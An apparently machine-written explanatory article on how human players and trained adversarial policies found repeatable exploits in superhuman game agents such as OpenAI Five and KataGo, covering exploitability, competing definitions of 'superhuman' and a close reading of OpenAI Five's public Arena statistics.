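# Human players finding exploits in superhuman game agents after public release

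## How game agents are built, tested and opened to the public

A game agent is a program that chooses moves or actions in a game. Between 2016 and 2019, such agents beat world-class players at Go, two-player poker, and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Researchers described several of them as superhuman, meaning better than the best humans, but "better" could mean having a better average record, winning matches against champions, or succeeding against every possible opponent. The difference began to matter when large numbers of people could play against some of the agents, because a few of them found ways to win repeatedly.

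The agents discussed here are OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built for Dota 2; AlphaStar, which Google's DeepMind built for StarCraft II; a few poker programs; and KataGo, an open-source Go program.

### The four games

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete on a square map with bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, gathers gold to buy it equipment, and sees only the parts of the map near friendly units and buildings. A team wins by destroying the main structure in the enemy base, typically after about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units at once (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

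StarCraft II tournament matches are usually one against one. Each player picks one of three races, starts with some workers, builds an economy and an army, and has to send out scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the agent of the same name, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best.

Heads-up poker is played by two players. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards are revealed over four rounds of betting. At each turn a player folds, matches the opponent's bet or raises. Bet sizes are fixed in the limit version. Players in the no-limit version can bet any number of their remaining chips, which increases the number of decision points from about $10^{14}$ to more than $10^{160}$ (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*).

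Go is a game for two players on a board of 19 by 19 lines, which both can see in full. On each turn, a player places a stone or passes. A player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board. Once both players pass, the one with more territory wins.

All four are zero-sum: whatever one side gains, the other loses. (In Dota 2 each team counts as one side.)

### Self-play and what it leaves out

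An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In modern agents the policy is usually a large neural network, and it is usually improved through self-play, in which the agent plays copies or past versions of itself. OpenAI Five began with random parameters and no human games. After each batch of play, the training algorithm made the actions that had led to reward more likely, and the updated network became the next opponent. OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games but consistently followed basic human strategies after several days.

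KataGo searches through possible continuations before it moves, and its network learns to imitate the result of that search and to predict the winner. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a "league", a growing population of agents, some of which were trained only to beat one particular rival. The leading no-limit poker programs of the mid-2010s solved a smaller version of poker that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, then matched situations in real play to situations in the smaller game.

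In self-play, an agent trains only on situations that its own play leads to. If no version of the agent ever tries a tactic, training doesn't teach it how to respond. Berner and colleagues give an example from their Dota 2 agent. Roshan is a powerful monster that stays in a fixed spot on the map and rewards the team that kills it. Early versions of the agent were far too weak to fight Roshan, so they learned to keep away, and later versions that might have won still avoided it. The developers therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes so little that even a weak team could kill it by chance. For similar reasons, they randomised the heroes' starting strength, the line-ups and the equipment.

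An agent can also forget skills during training. If a narrow set of tactics is enough to beat recent versions of itself, its ability to answer other tactics may decay, which Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. To counter this, OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against older versions of itself. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe what seems to be the same problem in a Go agent they trained using the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. On some nearly full boards, the agent predicted a certain win when it was about to lose. Their best guess is that it had encountered such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten how they end.

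People can produce out-of-distribution play, meaning situations unlike those in the agent's training, without being especially good at the game. OpenAI saw this early with its first Dota 2 agent. In March 2017, the agent beat scripted bots but "got confused against humans", and it began to beat human players only after the team randomised the training games. Later, one test player kept beating the one-on-one version until the team widened the randomisation again.

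Mathematicians have shown that idealised versions of self-play converge on play that nobody can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that easy tricks tend to turn up during self-play, so training removes them. Any weaknesses that remain should be hard to find. But real training runs differ from the idealised versions, and a designer cannot tell from the training curve which weaknesses remain.

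### Measuring a weakness

An exploit is a repeatable way to beat one opponent by taking advantage of a particular weakness in how it plays. A player can have an excellent record and still be open to an exploit, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

Take an agent that plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win scores 1, a loss −1, a tie 0. It meets a crowd that is far too fond of scissors: 80% scissors, 10% rock, 10% paper. The agent's rock earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a game against this crowd, its paper earns 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, and its scissors break even. Its average is

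$$0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times (-0.7) + 0.3 \times 0 = +0.07.$$

Over ten thousand games, the agent finishes about 700 points ahead. Against one person who always plays paper, however, it wins the 30% of games in which it plays scissors and loses the 40% in which it plays rock, an average of −0.10 points per game. If the agent is frozen, meaning that its policy no longer changes while people play it, this person can keep gaining points for as long as they like.

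Always playing paper is the best response to this agent: the strategy that does best against one fixed, known opponent. Exploitability puts a number on the damage. Write $u(x,y)$ for the agent's average payoff when it plays strategy $x$ and the opponent plays $y$. The value of the game, $v^*$, is the most that a perfect player can guarantee whatever the opponent does:

$$v^* = \max_x \min_y u(x,y).$$

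The exploitability of $x$ is how far the agent falls short of that value against its best response:

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v^* - \min_y u(x,y).$$

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on algorithms for solving such games, uses this form of exploitability. Some papers instead average the figure over the two player positions, which matters when comparing numbers. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, and the agent's worst case is −0.10, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.10) = 0.10.

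An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, meaning that no opponent can average more than the value of the game against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option at random a third of the time. It scores zero on average against the players who favor scissors, while the flawed agent scored 0.07. Always playing rock would score 0.70 against those players but lose every game to anyone who noticed. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker programs that model their opponents, describes the same tradeoff, noting that a best response can itself become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

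Exploitability can be computed exactly only for small games. Leduc hold'em, a toy poker with six cards, has 936 distinct situations that a player can tell apart, and a computer can find the best response directly. Heads-up limit hold'em is barely small enough for an exact calculation. No-limit hold'em and Go are too large, so researchers look for a strong opponent and treat its winnings against the agent as a lower bound on exploitability.

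Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. A game of chess or Go ends in a win, a loss or perhaps a draw, and an agent that plays without randomness either has a losing line or does not. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is therefore exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest distinguishing such cases by how much training it takes to find the exploit.

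### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In the example, the agent beats the crowd by 0.07 a game, the crowd beats the paper player by 0.70, and the paper player beats the agent by 0.10. The paper player would rank last in any league table, even though it beats the agent, which would rank first. Game theorists call a relation with this kind of loop non-transitive, and where it holds, you cannot tell from a ranking who will win a given pairing.

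Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that such loops become rarer as skill increases. They describe games that people enjoy as having a wide middle, where players of similar skill counter one another's styles, and a narrow tip, where the stronger player simply wins. They prove that Go contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, but most of these are too weak for any human to bother playing. If their description holds at superhuman skill levels, a superhuman agent should lose only to other very strong players. Wang and colleagues offer KataGo as a counterexample, since the programs they trained to beat it lose to amateurs.

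Claims about an agent's strength often rest on indirect comparisons. Part of the case for KataGo's strength is that it beat another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. This is good evidence of how KataGo would do against professionals who play normal Go, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against someone who plays strangely on purpose.

### Three kinds of test

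A short match against champions tests whether an agent can beat the best people when they play roughly as they would against each other. A win is strong evidence of skill but poor evidence that the agent has no exploitable weaknesses, because the champions get only a few games and have every reason to spend them on the strategies they know best. Even the paper player above, who has a real and permanent edge, would need roughly 280 games before a margin of 0.10 could be distinguished from luck by the usual threshold of two standard errors. A tactic that wins nearly every time would show up in far fewer games, but somebody has to think of it first. Berner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their own match with the world champions, and it was their reason for opening OpenAI Five to the public a few days later in an event called the Arena.

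Open play offers many people, odd styles and time to experiment, which a match lacks. It still measures the agent against whoever happens to turn up, so a 0.07 average against players with bad habits partly reflects those habits. The rules of access matter at least as much as the number of players, because they determine whether people know they are facing the agent, can play the same version again the next day, and can swap notes in between. When AlphaStar joined the public StarCraft II ladder, Blizzard Entertainment's notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, said that it would play anonymously. Blizzard explained, in a statement reprinted in PC Gamer's *The StarCraft 2 AI that kicked ass in January*, that anonymity would keep the games as close as possible to normal ladder matches. That makes sense for measuring a rating but is bad for finding exploits, since a player who cannot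 recognise the agent cannot come back to it with a plan.

A long period without known exploits is weak evidence that an agent has no weaknesses. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses that their search found.

To search deliberately for weaknesses, researchers freeze the agent and train a second one, an adversarial policy, whose only goal is to beat it. In the Go work, the attacker could make only legal moves, but during training it had access to the target network's evaluation of any position. To make sure they had found a weakness rather than built a stronger Go program, the researchers tracked the computing power they used and looked for a loop of the kind described above, in which the attacker loses to players whom the target beats easily. In poker, Lisý and Bowling used a much simpler attacker,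 which has access to the target's strategy and looks one action ahead, and found large weaknesses in programs that were nearly tied in tournament play.

A successful search for a weakness proves that the weakness exists, but a failed search proves little. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against successive versions of a chess agent, and it beat an early version but none of the later ones. They think it failed because it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, and they do not claim that those versions were free of weaknesses. Humans may also be unable to find, or exploit at the board, a weakness that a machine found with full access to its target.

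The human tests in the table differ mostly in who got to play and under what conditions. The AlphaStar dates come from DeepMind and the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

| System | Year | Format | Who could play |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 agent | 2017 | Games at The International, the yearly championship | Players at the event |
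| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Best-of-three match | OG, the reigning world champions |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | Arena: four days of online games | The public |
| AlphaStar | 2018 | Two five-game matches | The professionals TLO and MaNa |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | One live exhibition game | MaNa |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | Anonymous ranked games on the European ladder | Players who opted in |
| DeepStack and Libratus (poker) | 2016–17 | Heads-up no-limit hold'em | Professional players |
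| KataGo | 2022–23 | Ordinary games on KGS, a public Go server | A Go expert who had studied an adversarial policy's games |

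## Three views of what a human win shows

Observers have drawn three conclusions from results such as a person beating a champion-level agent ten times in a row. On the average-record view, an agent is superhuman if it beats nearly everyone, including champions, and ten losses do little to change that. On the worst-case view, an agent should be tested against opponents who look for its weaknesses, so a loss that anyone can reproduce matters more than thousands of wins. On the adaptation view, the losses chiefly show that people can learn from a few games, unlike an agent that is no longer being trained.

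People who hold these views agree on more than that summary suggests. Wang and colleagues, who made the best-known argument for worst-case testing, call KataGo superhuman in the title of their paper. OpenAI bases its claim for OpenAI Five on the agent's record, but it also opened the agent to the public to look for exploits. They disagree mainly about what to expect when an agent next plays someone who has studied it.

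### The average-record view

Berner and colleagues claim that OpenAI Five's win over the world champions, OG, showed that self-play can reach "superhuman performance on a difficult task". They admit that playing "at a superhuman level" is a vague goal, and they replace it with finding a policy that maximises the probability of beating professional players. By that definition, a weakness counts only to the extent that professionals find and exploit it.

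More recent papers use "superhuman" in the same way. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent for an online strategy game in which two players spread armies across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's base. They left one unchanged version of the agent on the public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. They write that these records are "the sense in which we call the agent superhuman". By this standard, an agent can be superhuman even if it loses many games to one person, as long as it wins most of them. Viliam Lisý also co-wrote the study that found large weaknesses in leading poker programs, so the same researcher can use both standards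 for different purposes.

In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) call their agent Obscuro superhuman after it beat the top-ranked human 16–4 in a 20-game match of Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Equal players would produce this result about 1.2% of the time. Zhang and Sandholm point out that a single loss proves little in a game with hidden information, since even a player following an exact equilibrium strategy will sometimes lose to someone who moves at random. A serious argument based on human wins therefore has to rest on wins that someone can repeat.

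The most explicit definition of "superhuman" comes from outside game research. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rank AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill. An "Exceptional" system reaches at least the 99th percentile, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues classify the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program, as Exceptional, and AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman. They describe these placements as approximate, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead lists AlphaGo as superhuman in a single domain.

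"Outperforms 100% of humans" could mean that no human would rank above the agent in a league table, or that no human beats the agent more often than not. The two readings are equivalent for most agents, but not for KataGo, because a Go expert who would rank far below it has beaten a KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games. Percentiles describe rankings, which favours the league-table reading and makes the definition a natural fit for the average-record view, even though it sounds stricter than a good average.

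Holders of this view could also draw on an argument by Morris and colleagues about testing general-purpose AI systems. If testers give a system a very broad set of tasks and keep adding new ones, they argue, any failures the testers miss will eventually be so specialised or atypical that they hardly matter in practice. They add that individual people are inconsistent too. Their argument is about breadth across tasks, but applied to games it would suggest that an odd tactic nobody uses is no reason not to call an agent superhuman. The analogy is weak because opponents, unlike tasks, look for a system's failures.

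OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its competitive games in Arena, a four-day public event. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, defended the agent's record in a statement quoted in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. He called the event a test of whether the agent was exploitable "given the entire Internet trying to break it". He said that players had teamed up and catalogued its weaknesses, but that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from".

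Brockman claimed only that none of OpenAI Five's exploits was easy to carry out, and the same article reports that one team beat it ten times. He was comparing it with hand-written bots, which often fall to a trick that any beginner can copy. Before the Arena opened, OpenAI (2019) had posed the harder question of how far the agent was exploitable or could "otherwise be reliably beaten". The evidence may support Brockman's claim about ease and still leave the question about reliability open. He also said that the result gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be made robust, which is a lot to infer from four days with one agent in one game.

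Still, the Arena was a test that the agent could have failed. Before it opened, the pseudonymous writer gwern, who followed the OG match online, complained that OG had never pushed the agent hard enough to show whether it still played badly when behind. Gwern wrote that if players around the world coordinated and still could not force it into a long game or "cheese" it (beat it with a gimmick), it would be safe to conclude that the agent was very good.

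The best argument for the average-record view is that human champions also lose, often to opponents who have prepared for them, and keep their titles. If being the best required never losing to a well-prepared opponent, no human would qualify. OG, for example, won the 2018 Dota 2 world championship. Rondina's *OpenAI Five return to face reigning Dota 2 champions OG* reports that the team had failed to qualify for any of the season's major tournaments by the time it met OpenAI Five. One ranking site put it 11th in the world. Many teams had found ways to beat OG, but it was still the reigning champion.

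That argument works well against the claim that a superhuman agent must be invincible, but less well against a specific pattern of losses. A champion who falls for a trick is usually ready for it the next day. If amateurs could beat the champion nine times out of ten with the same trick for months, people would start to doubt the title. A title also records who won a tournament, whereas "superhuman" is a claim about every human. And if the reigning champions were only the 11th-best team, beating them is not quite the same as beating the best. In a blog post about the match, machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote that he did not think this ranking mattered, because OpenAI Five had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private and he expected more training to close any remaining gap with the best team.

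### The worst-case view

Adam Gleave and several of his co-authors on the KataGo paper work at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. They and their lead author, Tony Wang, contrast AI systems' average-case performance, which has improved quickly, with their worst-case performance, which nobody knows how to guarantee. They ask whether improving average-case performance eventually leads to good worst-case performance too. If so, developers who want a robust agent need only make it stronger.

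Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be an unusually difficult target. It was far stronger than any human. Each player in Go is also always trying to make the other err, so a good record should be a better guide to worst-case performance in Go than in most fields. The researchers nonetheless trained attackers that lost to amateurs but won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

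They don't require perfect play. Go is far too complex for anyone to compute the best move in every position, so they say they knew beforehand that KataGo must have weak spots, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one with reasonable effort.

Other writers use stricter standards. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) calls an agent "perfect" only if it picks an optimal move from every legal position, as judged by an exact solver, and "superhuman" if it merely beats people or strong programs. The study compares the two in Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for a solver to check every move. Perfection is stricter than zero exploitability, because an agent that plays badly only in positions it never allows to arise is imperfect even though no opponent can profit from it. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a theoretical paper, calls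 a hypothetical general-purpose system "superhuman" only if it outperforms a representative rational human in at least one game and is never outperformed in any. Under this definition, which KataGo's attackers do not use, one game in which that human came out ahead would disqualify the system.

Poker researchers adopted the worst-case standard because of the structure of their game. A player who bluffs too often, or always bets the same amount with a strong hand, loses money to anyone who notices, so researchers design programs to approximate an equilibrium strategy and measure the remaining error as exploitability. Zhang and Sandholm give the same reason for having Obscuro randomise some of its moves. Otherwise, an opponent who knew its strategy, or had worked it out by watching, could take advantage of it. Exploitability also has the advantage of not depending on which opponents a program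 faces.

Behind all this is an argument about averages. Suppose that an agent wins a fraction $a$ of its games against ordinary play and a fraction $b$ against one particular trick, and that opponents use the trick in a fraction $p$ of games. Its record is

$$R = (1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

Take some invented numbers. The agent wins 99.9% of ordinary games but only 10% of games in which it meets the trick, and one opponent in two hundred knows the trick. Then

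$$R = 0.995 \times 0.999 + 0.005 \times 0.10 \approx 0.9945.$$

Now somebody posts the trick online and half of the opponents take it up:

$$R = 0.5 \times 0.999 + 0.5 \times 0.10 \approx 0.55.$$

The agent has not changed, but its win rate has fallen from 99.45% to about 55%. Another agent might have no such weakness and lose 0.55% of its games through bad luck. Before the post, the two would have had the same win rate, so nobody could have told from it which one was about to start losing far more often.

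Someone who favours average records can reply that $p$ is an empirical matter and is usually tiny in practice, since tricks may be hard to find, hard to carry out, or not worth the bother. But opponents choose $p$, and they will push it higher when they have more to gain. The same weakness may therefore have a very different $p$ in a four-day event with no prize for beating the bot than in a market where money is at stake. Wang and colleagues name automated trading and autonomous vehicles as systems in which a failure of this kind could have serious consequences. This argument seems right, but its force depends on the setting. Someone who wants a sparring partner needs to know little more than the average record.

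It is also unfair to apply the worst-case standard only to the agent, because people have worst cases too, and theirs may be worse. Nobody can freeze a human champion, copy them and train against the copy for months, so nobody knows how a champion would fare against the kind of attack used on KataGo. The worst-case standard is a good test of whether an agent is safe to rely on, but a poor basis for saying that humans are better than the agent unless humans have faced the same test.

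### The adaptation view

Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, captain of the Dota 2 team OG, gave the clearest statement of the adaptation view after his team lost 2–0. The commentator Purge asked him whether OG could take at least one win if it played five more matches on the spot, and N0tail said it certainly could. He said OG would start winning more over ten games, and over fifty, "I believe we'd start winning very very reliably."

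The Register (2019) quotes him as saying that he had thought the first game was won, and that OG had needed to split the bots up and exploit them. Irpan, whose blog post records the exchange with Purge, adds that N0tail later described flaws in how the agent used vision, meaning what each team can see on the map. In LiquidDota's *JerAx interview post OpenAI event*, his teammate Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka says that the agent would try more when it was behind and play very conservatively once it was winning, a habit he had noticed after two games and that a player could plan around.

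Irpan thought the forecast mattered more for what it showed about people than for what it implied about vision. He wrote that people take pride in "our ability to actively try new things based on very few examples". If someone demonstrated a machine that was impressive at this, he thought people would start to run out of excuses about AI.

Irpan also expected the public to find a winning trick in the Arena, but he thought the number of attempts would matter more than skill. He noted that a later version of AlphaGo had won all 60 of its games against professionals, and that far more than 60 people would try to beat OpenAI Five. N0tail expected one team to improve with practice, whereas Irpan expected someone in a large crowd to get lucky and find something that had not come up in the agent's training. Wins should be concentrated among players who return often if N0tail's mechanism matters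 more, but could come from anyone if Irpan's does, at least until the trick becomes widely known.

The best argument for the view is that the human players can keep learning while the agent stays fixed. By the time it played OG, OpenAI Five had accumulated about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that needing this much experience was a limitation, and named learning from less as a next challenge for the field. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the developers had switched off the agent's learning during the Arena. A team could lose on Friday, study the recording overnight and return on Saturday to an unchanged opponent. Wang and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry when they assume that their target follows a fixed policy, which they say is common for AI systems after release.

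People can learn to beat a fixed agent only if it has a weakness. The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is fixed, but an opponent gains nothing by studying it. The adaptation view therefore requires part of the worst-case view to be true. It adds an explanation of how humans find the weakness without a trained attacker. It also implies that the result of a long series depends on both the agent's strength and how fast the humans learn. If OG had lost the first ten of fifty games and won the last thirty, its overall score would not have shown how much each contributed.

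Little direct evidence supports N0tail's forecast. In the first game, The Register reports, OG was slightly ahead after 18 minutes, with 19 kills to the agent's 16. OG did worse in the second game, though one game is hardly enough to learn from. It fell behind and never recovered, and according to gwern's notes, it lost defensive towers within about ten minutes. OpenAI retired the agent from competition two days after the match, with only the Arena still to come.

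Results from two later agents come closer to a test. Zhang and Sandholm spread Obscuro's match over two days, with ten games a day, so that the human could analyse the first ten games overnight. The human still won only 4 of the 20. In the Generals.io experiment, the player whom the community regards as the best of all time played the same version of the agent 256 times and won 26% of the games. These totals don't show whether either player was improving towards the end, but together they are evidence against a general rule that a top human will reliably beat a frozen agent after about fifty games. They are weaker evidence against N0tail's own claim, which was about an agent in which he thought he could see particular flaws. Obscuro is also harder to predict than most agents, because it computes a new approximate equilibrium on each move and mixes some of its choices.

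People may also not bother to learn how to beat an agent. One participant in gwern's discussion doubted that professional teams would practise against OpenAI Five, because it played with only 17 heroes and their prize money came from the full game. Irpan expected every professional team to try, since beating the agent consistently would bring free publicity and a team that failed could keep quiet about it. If the first view is right, a shortage of professional wins would be partly due to professionals not practising against the agent.

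### The questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, and each has some evidence behind it.

The three views can be tested by how rare human wins are and whether the same people can repeat them. Scattered losses by the agent fit the average-record view. But if the agent had a 0.6% chance of losing each game, whoever the opponent, a given team would have about a one in five million chance of winning three in a row, so a streak that long needs another explanation. Wins only by strong teams after many games would favour the adaptation view, while wins by anyone who has read instructions for the exploit would favour the worst-case view.

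A human win may reflect a flaw in the agent's policy or the conditions of the test. In Dota 2, some conditions favored the agent and others favored the humans. OpenAI Five received all the visible information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to see it. It also reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with roughly 250 for a typical human response to a visual cue. Berner and colleagues do not think the differences in information biased the comparison much. The restricted hero pool may also have helped the agent. Another participant in gwern's discussion noted that it excluded the fast-moving heroes people use for "split pushing", which means slipping around the enemy team to destroy undefended buildings. The humans in the Arena, however, had unlimited retries against an opponent that never changed. A tactic that still works under different rules and settings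 is evidence of a flaw in the policy, but one that works only under the original conditions may be a product of the test.

The importance of a measured weakness depends partly on whether people can use it to win. If people can rarely use the weaknesses that trained attackers find, an agent could be highly exploitable by the researchers' measure and still unbeatable by any human, and little would be lost by leaving that measure out of the average-record view. If people can copy the attacks, as one of the researchers who attacked KataGo did, the measure gives early warning of human wins.

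Win rates against earlier versions, the usual evidence of progress, are not much help in judging whether greater strength removes the weakness. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from the previous year's championship, and a successor that OpenAI trained from scratch won more than 98% against the version that beat OG. All of these versions had broadly similar training, so the results do not establish that the later ones had fewer weaknesses that a human with an unusual plan could exploit. In 2019 another of gwern's commenters wrote that finding flaws in AlphaGo had proved impossible, probably because it searched ahead before moving. That explanation is hard to accept given the attack on KataGo, which also searches ahead.

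If developers train an agent on the games it lost, the trick stops working, and nobody finds a replacement, that supports the average-record view, because the human wins helped developers find a flaw they could fix. If attackers find a new variant after every repair, the problem is more than a single gap in the agent's training, as the worst-case view would suggest. The adaptation view also considers speed. Even if the repair holds, an agent that needs many thousands of practice games to learn what its opponent worked out in an evening is still the slower learner.

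## How rare and how repeatable the wins over OpenAI Five were

OpenAI Five lost 42 of its 7,257 competitive games against the public in April 2019. Ten of those losses were to the same team, which suggests that the team had worked out how to win rather than getting lucky.

While the event was still running, Greg Brockman told a reporter that OpenAI hoped to learn whether top teams could "learn to beat it consistently", and whether people could find exploits that would let even low-ranked teams win, according to Vice's *We Will Win*. At least one team seems to have learned to beat OpenAI Five consistently, and nobody seems to have found exploits that let low-ranked teams win, but the published figures need some checking first.

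### Who could play, and under what rules

OpenAI ran the Arena to look for exploits. It was open for about 78 hours, from 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April to 11:59 p.m. on Sunday 21 April. Anyone could enter by linking an account on Steam, the platform that distributes Dota 2, and requesting a server. Players could play against the agent or alongside it, and OpenAI sent the results to a public leaderboard. Most of the games (35,466) were cooperative and don't count towards the record.

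Both sides chose from the same 17 heroes, under the agent's usual limits on items. Player.One reports that teams could not ban heroes, which they normally do in tournaments to deny the opponent a favourite. There are

$$\binom{17}{5} = 6{,}188$$

ways to pick five heroes from 17, compared with about 168 million ways to pick five from the full 117. The agent had practised this small game for months, while the humans had lost most of the options they were used to. On the other hand, anyone studying the agent had far fewer line-ups to study.

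OpenAI could not easily have left the Arena open longer, because Valve, which makes Dota 2, regularly changes the game, and the agent needs more training after each change. In a Reddit Q&A during the event, an OpenAI team member posting as nadipity said the team hoped Valve had no update planned before the Arena closed. Several players asked for more time but didn't get it, so nobody knows how the humans would have done in a second week.

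### Whether the agent was frozen

WIN.gg reported that OpenAI had switched off learning, but this seems to conflict with the paper by Berner and colleagues, which dates the agent's training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, the day after the Arena closed. If the agent was still training that weekend, players might have been practising against an opponent that kept changing.

In the Q&A, nadipity passed on an answer from a colleague, "dfarhi", presumably David Farhi, a co-author of the paper. He said that the team had exported a frozen model a few days earlier and that the Arena games did not update it. Training had continued separately, with the agent playing only itself. He said the team would "probably" not switch to a newer model because the improvement would be too small to justify the technical risk.

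So the agent that people played almost certainly did not change during the event. However, Farhi was describing a plan, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have confirmed afterwards that the team kept to it. Switching to the newer version would probably have made little difference to the players, since Farhi said it was nearly the same.

Training on the Arena games would not have helped the agent much either because, Farhi said, they would be drowned out by the millions of games it played against itself. GamesBeat puts the entire Arena, including the cooperative games, at about 12 minutes of self-play data. The players knew about the freeze and saw it as an opportunity. Vice quotes Niklas "Wagamama" Högström, a Swedish Dota 2 player: "They are not learning, but we humans are. We will win."

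### What the 99.4% counts

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of its 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

A footnote adds that humans abandoned 3,140 of the games that the agent won. OpenAI counted these as wins because players often quit when they were losing. Some quit even earlier, right after choosing heroes, because they disliked the line-up they had ended up with. A small number probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the agent's record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses:

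$$\frac{4{,}075}{4{,}075 + 42} \approx 99.0\%.$$

The headline figure probably overstates the agent's strength a little, and 99.0% probably understates it. Leaving out the abandoned games amounts to assuming that the humans who quit would have won as often as those who played on, which is hard to believe of people who quit because they were losing. The choice matters little here, since human wins were rare either way. (GamesBeat mixes the two counts, giving 4,075 wins next to a win rate of 99.4%.)

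A more important error is to treat 99.4% as the share of players beaten rather than the share of games won. Berner and colleagues write in one place that OpenAI Five defeated "99.4% of human players", although elsewhere they correctly apply the figure to games. Several news reports made the same mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that the agent beat 99.4% of "all challengers". Clayton based her headline, *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*, on the win rate for games.

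Clayton's headline happens to be true: 29 of 3,193 teams (0.9%) won at least once, so 99.1% never did. But the share of games an agent wins can differ widely from the share of teams it beats. If 100 teams each played one game and lost, and another team played 100 games and won them all, the agent would have beaten 99% of the teams but won only half of its games. The two figures were close in the Arena because most teams played few games, with an average of 2.3 per team (7,257 games among 3,193 teams).

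The share of individual players who won is less certain, because the sources disagree on how many people played. OpenAI's closing tweet, which Engadget and Player.One quote, gave 30,937 players. GamesBeat gives 39,356, and none of the sources explains the larger number. WIN.gg counts 15,019 people in competitive games and 18,689 in cooperative ones, which fits OpenAI's total if about 2,800 people played both. Its competitive figure also fits the paper's count of 3,193 teams. Five-player teams would have 15,965 places in all, and some people presumably played for more than one team.

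GamesBeat reports that 115 different players won at least one game, which is 0.8% of everyone who played competitively, based on WIN.gg's figure for the total.

| What is counted | Human successes | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 42 | 7,257 | 0.58% |
| Games that the humans did not abandon | 42 | 4,117 | 1.0% |
| Teams with at least one win | 29 | 3,193 | 0.9% |
| Competitive players with at least one win | 115 | 15,019 | 0.8% |
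| Games played by teams with at least one win | 42 | about 175 | 24% |

The last row comes from GamesBeat's statement that teams with at least one win had a 24% win rate. If that rate is their total wins divided by their total games, the 29 teams played about 175 games, an average of six each.

Most of the 24% win rate follows from how the group was chosen, so it doesn't show that a small group of skilled teams could beat the agent one time in four. The group includes only teams that won at least once, so even if none of the 29 had won a second game, their combined rate would have been 29 out of 175, or about 17%. Only the 13 additional wins could show that anyone was able to repeat a win, and one team had nine of those.

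### The ten wins

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times, probably in a row. Player.One reports that a player with the username "ainodehna" led the team to a ten-game winning streak. ONE Esports also calls it a streak and says the team used the same strategy throughout, but the two reports may share a source. Engadget says only that one team won ten games, GamesBeat's wording does not make clear whether the wins were consecutive, and the paper does not mention streaks.

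The reports of shorter streaks are less reliable because they don't fit the paper's total of 42 wins by 29 teams. According to Engadget, three other teams won three games in a row. With the ten-win streak, those four teams would have at least 19 wins, leaving at most 23 for the other 25 teams, each of which won at least once. GamesBeat says that four teams won two in a row, three won three, and one won ten. Even if its counts of shorter streaks include the teams with longer ones, those four teams would have at least 10 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 18 wins, leaving at most 24 for the other 25, which is one too few.

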